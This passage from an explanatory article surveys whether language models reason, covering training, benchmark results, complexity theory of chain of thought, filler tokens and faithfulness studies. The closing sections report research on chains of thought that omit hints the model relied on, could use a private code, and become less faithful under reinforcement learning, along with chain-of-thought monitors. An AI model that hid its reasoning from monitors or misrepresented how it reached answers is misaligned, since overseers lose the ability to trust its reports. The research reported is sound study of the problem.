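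But training can also reinforce the wrong sequence of steps. Suppose the correct first step leads to a right answer only 1% of the time, because the model usually makes mistakes in later steps, while a shortcut leads to a right answer 10% of the time. Training will then reinforce the shortcut. A better base model that could finish the solution more often would learn the correct method from the same rewards. So Yue and colleagues' results may partly reflect the base models they used.

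The theory assumes that skills never change, so it cannot show whether reinforcement learning creates new ones. Barzilai and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned to combine skills from pretraining in new ways, but they consider it unclear how far models can learn completely new skills this way.

### What models take from their training text

If most of the skills come from pretraining, what models learn there matters. Ruis and colleagues investigated this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). For two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, they estimated how much each of five million pretraining documents had influenced the models' answers to simple questions.

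For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For mathematical questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, they tended to show how to solve that kind of problem, for example with a formula or a piece of code, and almost never contained the answer itself. The same documents were influential for many questions that needed the same method. The models had apparently learned a procedure from examples with other numbers. This is good evidence against simple memorization of answers, but weaker evidence against Kambhampati's account of approximate retrieval, in which a model can also retrieve and adapt pieces of a method. The study was limited to easy questions and five million documents, a small sample of the training data.

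The way a solution is written also affects what a model learns from it. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, trained versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. In one version, the training solutions restated the equation after every operation:

- Subtract 10 from both sides. The equation is now −4(2x + 13) = −132.
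- Divide both sides by −4. The equation is now 2x + 13 = 33.

In another version, the solutions listed the operations and the final answer but never restated the equation. A model trained on these solutions has to keep track of everything since the beginning, while a model trained on solutions that restate the equation can work out the next step from the last line alone.

Nadgir and colleagues represent solutions of the first kind as paths through a de Bruijn graph. Each point in the graph is a short run of recent tokens, and each arrow, or edge, adds one more token. A graph can have far fewer edges than paths. For example, a graph with 20 stages of two points each, where both points connect to both points at the next stage, has 1,048,576 paths but only 76 edges. A model that learns the edges can combine them into paths it has never seen. Nadgir and colleagues prove that if training examples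 are random paths, the expected number needed to cover a fraction 1 − ε of all paths is at most the number of edges divided by ε. To cover 95% of the paths in this example, a model would need at most 1,520 examples on average.

The experiments agreed with the theory. The model that restated the equation after every operation got 97.3% of answers right, compared with 58.7% for the model that never restated it. A model trained to answer without any working got 56.4%, so working that never restated the equation added only 2.3 percentage points. Such working was also unreliable, since 16.6% of the correct answers reached this way followed incorrect steps.

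Writing the equation each time had a drawback. The researchers sometimes inserted a random operation into the working, such as adding 5 to both sides, which a careful solver could undo. When they did this at 30% of steps, the model that restated the equation solved 190 problems, while the model that never restated it solved 428. The first model relied so heavily on the latest equation that it carried forward any mistake in it.

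Larger models also seem to work from recent text. Nadgir and colleagues limited Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to reading the problem and the most recent part of their chain of thought, about a tenth of its average length. Both models kept roughly 90% of their accuracy on GSM8K and 80% on MATH-500, a collection of harder mathematics problems. When Qwen3-14B could see only a random selection of earlier tokens instead, its accuracy fell almost to zero on both benchmarks.

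Nadgir and colleagues conclude that pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning are two ends of a spectrum. They define pattern recognition unusually, by how much earlier text a model needs rather than by how closely a problem resembles its training examples. A model could work from the last line alone and still choose each step by its resemblance to those examples. But the equation experiment shows that the same network can learn either a method that works or one that barely beats guessing the answer without working it out, depending on how its training solutions are written. Failure on one task is therefore poor evidence about what language models in general can do.

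### Results on new problems

The most direct way to rule out memory is to give models problems whose answers are not in their training text. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made for this purpose. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Its creators, Chollet and colleagues, reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

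No person or proof checker helps the model during the test, but people may have helped it beforehand. Practice puzzles are public, and developers can generate many more like them for training. A newer test, ARC-AGI-3, puts models in unfamiliar interactive games without instructions, and the best models scored under 1% when it came out in March 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. Even the lower score is a large improvement in eight months.

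A model may get the right answer on these puzzles by using the wrong rule. A group led by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tested this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). They used simpler puzzles of the same type, each built around a concept such as "inside" or "above", and asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the puzzles were given as text, o3 got about as many grids right as people did, but its rules relied more often than people's on superficial features that happened to fit the examples. For instance, the text represents each colour as a digit, so a rule might depend on which digit is larger, which has nothing to do with the picture.

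This finding is a good reason not to equate a score on ARC-AGI-2 with an understanding of the concepts behind the puzzles. But it relies on the models' own descriptions of their rules, and the addition example shows that a model can describe a method it did not use. The study also predates the models that now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-2. In addition, a rule that fits the examples only by accident should often fail on a new grid.

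Mathematical research is harder to explain this way, because a proof must include the steps. The unit distance problem had been open for decades, so the OpenAI model that solved it cannot have remembered the solution. However, a finished proof does not show how many attempts failed or who recognized the one that worked, and people can contribute a great deal by sorting through the attempts without writing any of the argument.

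The human contribution is better documented for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day, and a 76,000-line version followed within the week.

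Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, cautions against concluding too much from such results because people guided the work and because software can check the answers in mathematics. Both are true of the Riemann proof. Alpöge's guidance may have supplied the ideas that made the problem tractable, so the proof does not show that Claude could have solved it alone. A checker also lets a model try a step and try another if it fails, which makes up for a lot of unreliability.

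But Lean only accepts or rejects steps. According to Alpöge, Claude did much of the work of proposing them, and it is difficult to see how resemblance to earlier proofs could have produced the whole argument without the model carrying out linked steps. Marcus's point about checking is stronger outside mathematics. A doctor with an unusual patient or a lawyer with a new kind of case has no equivalent of Lean, so a model's mistakes can survive into its final answer.

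## Whether the written steps do the reasoning

When Quanta Magazine asked whether outside software had helped OpenAI's model solve the unit distance problem, Sébastien Bubeck replied that anyone could look at its chain of thought. On this view, the reasoning happens in the written steps. Subbarao Kambhampati's group disagrees in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). They suspect the text improves answers because it follows a consistent pattern from training, regardless of what the words mean to a reader.

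The dispute mixes the question of whether a model needs the written steps to reach its answer with the question of whether those steps describe how it got there. Theorists have answered much of the first question.

### What a single pass can compute

Theorists compare a forward pass to a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys this work.

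Under the usual assumptions, a transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it at every input length, and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of that length. Each gate computes AND, OR or NOT, or checks whether most of its inputs are 1. Because their depth is fixed, these circuits can perform many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence, however long the input is.

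*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) notes that TC⁰ includes multiplication and sorting, so being limited to TC⁰ does not explain why small transformers struggle to learn multiplication.

Tracking something through a long series of changes is probably outside TC⁰. Suppose there are five cups, with a ball under the cup in position 2. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 4, then 1 and 4, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 3 and 5. The ball moves to 4, moves to 1, stays there, moves to 3 and ends at 5. A model that writes "4, 1, 1, 3, 5" needs only the last number and the next swap at each step, so each pass does only a simple computation, however many swaps there are.

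A model that must answer at once could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. That takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. A longer list needs more rounds, but the model has a fixed number of layers. With five or more cups, this problem is among the hardest in the class NC¹, whose circuits can grow in depth in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as theorists widely believe, no transformer can solve the problem in one pass for lists of every length.

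In practice, though, a network with dozens of layers may be able to handle quite a long list. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Brösamle and Eckstein construct networks that solve such problems in one pass, with a depth that grows only as the logarithm of the longest input's length. But they warn that transformers are hard to train on these tasks. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), transformers that had to combine rearrangements of five items without written steps usually had an accuracy of about 20%, no better than guessing.

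### How the number of steps matters

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on how much it may write before answering. For an input of length n:

- With steps proportional to log n, it gains little. Under standard conjectures, it still cannot decide whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links.
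- With steps proportional to n, it can solve the cup problem and any other that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states.
- With a number of steps that is polynomial in n, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps, then uses attention to look up what the machine last stored at its current position. A computation of t steps therefore takes about t tokens. Conversely, a computer can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps.

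These results assume an idealized form of attention, slightly unusual normalization and numerical precision that increases with the length of the text. Brösamle and Eckstein get a similar result with ordinary attention and low precision, provided the network grows slowly with the length of the computation. A polynomial number of steps can also be very large. If an input of n tokens takes n³ steps, an input of 1,000 tokens would need a billion tokens of working.

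Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that allowing more steps keeps adding power. Let CoT(r(n)) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve in at most a constant multiple of r(n) steps. Then, for any ε > 0,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)), where r(n) ≥ n.

The symbol ⊊ means that the second set contains everything in the first and something more. For example, some problems can be solved in about n^1.01 steps, but not in any constant multiple of n.

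The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a transformer could solve no more problems in n² steps than in n. Take a problem solvable in n³ steps, and pad each input with meaningless symbols to a length of N = n^1.5. Measured by the new length, the problem takes N² steps, so by assumption N steps are enough. A transformer could write the padding itself and solve the original problem in about n^1.5 steps, which is fewer than n², so it could solve no more problems in n³ steps than in n². Repeating the argument would make all powers of n equivalent, which contradicts a classic theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have enough extra time.

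The theorem requires r(n) to grow smoothly, and it keeps most of Merrill and Sabharwal's idealizations. Unlike the result about cups, it does not depend on an unproved conjecture. But it shows only that some problems need the extra steps, and those problems may not resemble any that people want to solve.

### Learning the steps

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a way to predict when it will. They used RASP-L, a programming language without loops in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. They conjecture that a transformer trained on short examples will probably also solve longer ones if:

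- a single transformer can solve the task at every length;
- a simple RASP-L program can express the solution; and
- the training examples are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works on them but fails on longer inputs.

Counting meets these conditions. Given 2 and 5, the model must write 2, 3, 4, 5, so at each step it only has to add one to the last number and check whether it has reached the end. A transformer trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers could count almost perfectly through sequences of 100. Transformers trained on addition in its usual format did not generalize to longer problems, but they did after Zhou and colleagues changed the format so that a simple program could do the addition.

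Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the trained network contains the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large untrained network chaotically mixes many computations.

Huang and colleagues have since proved that in a very simple case, a one-layer transformer trained on written solutions to tracking problems learns to solve them. How well it handles longer problems depends on their structure. On a dial with six positions, only one turn leads from 2 to 5. With five cups, many rearrangements take a ball from position 2 to position 4, which makes it harder for attention to settle on the relevant step. The transformer can handle dial problems much longer than its training examples, but cup problems only up to a fixed multiple of the length of those examples.

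Huang and colleagues also proved that further training can overcome this limit. The model trains on its own written solutions to longer problems, and each round doubles the length of the problems it can solve.

### Dots instead of steps

If the extra passes matter more than the words, meaningless text might work just as well. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this by having a small transformer write a row of dots before its answer. The task was to say whether a list contained three strings whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of 10. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. On lists of 12 strings, the model got 100% right with dots. A model trained to answer immediately got 66%, close to chance.

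The dots give the network more places to compute. It can add the first string to the second at one dot while adding the first to the third at another. The final pass then checks whether any sum has a match.

Models needed special training to do this. Those trained only on dots did no better than models without them. The models that succeeded were also trained on written solutions whose sums could be worked out independently. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results did not help. Pfau and colleagues also noted that two commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with dots on common tests.

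Larger models can now benefit from filler text without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) gave systems of equations to two large open models and added dots or other filler before the answer. Accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. The gains were smaller on some other tasks. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%.

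Brauer and colleagues could also see what the models were computing. In the addition task, the two numbers appeared in the internal states at the dots, and the sum appeared just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers were still there but the sum was missing. In a simpler addition task, the researchers copied the states at the dots from one question to another. The model then gave the first question's answer 13% of the time, and that answer usually moved far up the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

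So a model can do useful computation while writing text that gives a reader no information. But dots cannot replace every chain of thought. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer given any polynomial number of dots can still solve only problems in TC⁰. In the cup problem, the dots don't record where the ball is.

### Steps from the wrong maze

Kambhampati's group went further and trained some models on written steps from a different problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example included a maze, a record of a standard search algorithm exploring it, and a correct path. For some models, the researchers shuffled the search records so that each maze was paired with the record from another maze.

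On new mazes of the same kind, models trained on the right records solved 79.9%, models trained on the shuffled records solved 83.3%, and a model trained only on the paths solved 10%. In another version of the experiment, the researchers tested models on cave-like mazes from a generator not used in training. Models trained on the right records solved 62.1%, while those trained on shuffled records solved 95.4%, although none of their written searches were valid.

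This is strong evidence that written steps can help without being true, but weaker evidence that they usually work this way. The irrelevant search records may have acted like Pfau's dots, allowing the network extra computation to find the path internally. For mazes of fixed size, the theory doesn't require the model to write down its search. When the models trained on the right records found a correct path through a familiar kind of maze, their written search was also valid 97.7% of the time, so they had apparently learned much of the procedure. That figure fell to about 52% in a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than those in training.

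### Hints left out of the chain

In 2025, Chen and colleagues studied what chains of thought leave out by putting hints into questions and checking whether reasoning models mentioned the ones they had relied on. Brauer and colleagues report that the models often did so less than 20% of the time. Rates vary a lot with the method. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases, compared with 39% in Chen's study. The newer study used more obvious hints and counted more kinds of wording as an acknowledgment, and the model may have been updated.

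Reasoning models seem to mention such influences more often than ordinary ones. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), R1 mentioned the cue in 0% to 59% of the answers it had changed, depending on the type of cue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model, never exceeded 7%.

If a chain leaves out a hint that the model used, it is not a complete account of how the model reached its answer, but the steps it does contain may still have mattered. Following a hint also takes very little computation, so a model can do it without writing the hint down.

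### Changing one step

A more direct test is to alter a step and see whether the answer changes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The questions came from GSM8K (math word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice academic questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The table shows how often the error led to a wrong answer.

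| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma, which has 9 billion weights, usually recovered from the error on easy arithmetic but often followed it on hard reasoning. The type of error also differed, because Jia and Mu had changed numbers in GSM8K and inserted false statements elsewhere. They therefore tried false statements on GSM8K and changed numbers on a set of hard arithmetic problems. Difficulty mattered far more than the type of error, as Gemma carried through 6.5% of errors on GSM8K and 64.5% on the hard arithmetic.

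The 40.9% figure is probably too high. In a random sample, human annotators found that the model had followed the error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. Their figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and zero, so the benchmarks stayed in the same order. All the models were small, and Jia and Mu measured difficulty by each model's own accuracy, so the results may reflect the models' abilities as much as the tasks.

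The third model learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained by reinforcement learning. It carried fewer errors through on hard tasks, and the rate at which it carried them through did not rise steadily with difficulty. Jia and Mu suggest that reinforcement learning taught it to check its work. That is plausible, but their automatic labels counted too many cases as explicit self-correction. A low rate is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the model notices and repairs a bad step or that it never uses the step.

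Jia and Mu go too far in calling the steps on easy tasks "decorative". Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 84.6% of GSM8K questions correctly with written steps but only 8.7% when told to answer directly. Yet in Jia and Mu's test, an error in one step rarely led the same model to a wrong answer. The model can still use the question and may redo the damaged step later, so it may need the chain as a whole without needing every step. Quanta Magazine describes a similar result from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. In large open reasoning models, 30% to 60% of steps had little effect on the answer, and removing half of them barely reduced accuracy.

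### Needed but not faithful

Even when a model needs its written steps, they may not mean what they appear to mean. In the cup problem, a model could use a private code in which "4" means position 1 and "1" means position 3. The model would still depend on the steps, since changing a number would change its answer, but anyone who read the numbers as ordinary positions would misunderstand what it was doing. The theory requires the text to carry information from one pass to the next, but that information doesn't have to be in plain English.

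Training that rewards only the final answer does not prevent this. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave one of their correctly trained maze models reinforcement learning, its accuracy on one kind of maze rose from 40.8% to 63.7%, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid search fell from 89% to 52.1%. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning probably does not encourage faithful chains of thought.

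A chain of thought can still be useful for catching a dangerous plan, even if it leaves out some of what influenced the model. Brauer and colleagues cite an argument by Emmons and colleagues that, without considerable help, models struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor when a task requires them to write it down.

Researchers can also compare the text with the computation behind it. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) trace an approximate circuit for each sentence and measure how well the circuits match the written argument. They stress that a chain of thought can be correct without being faithful to the model's computation, so checking its logic is not enough to show that it is faithful.

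These methods need access to a model's internal states, and Jia and Mu's test needs a chain of thought that researchers can edit. Outsiders have neither for the leading commercial models, whose developers withhold the raw text. Even the chain of thought that Bubeck invited people to read was a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with help from another OpenAI model.
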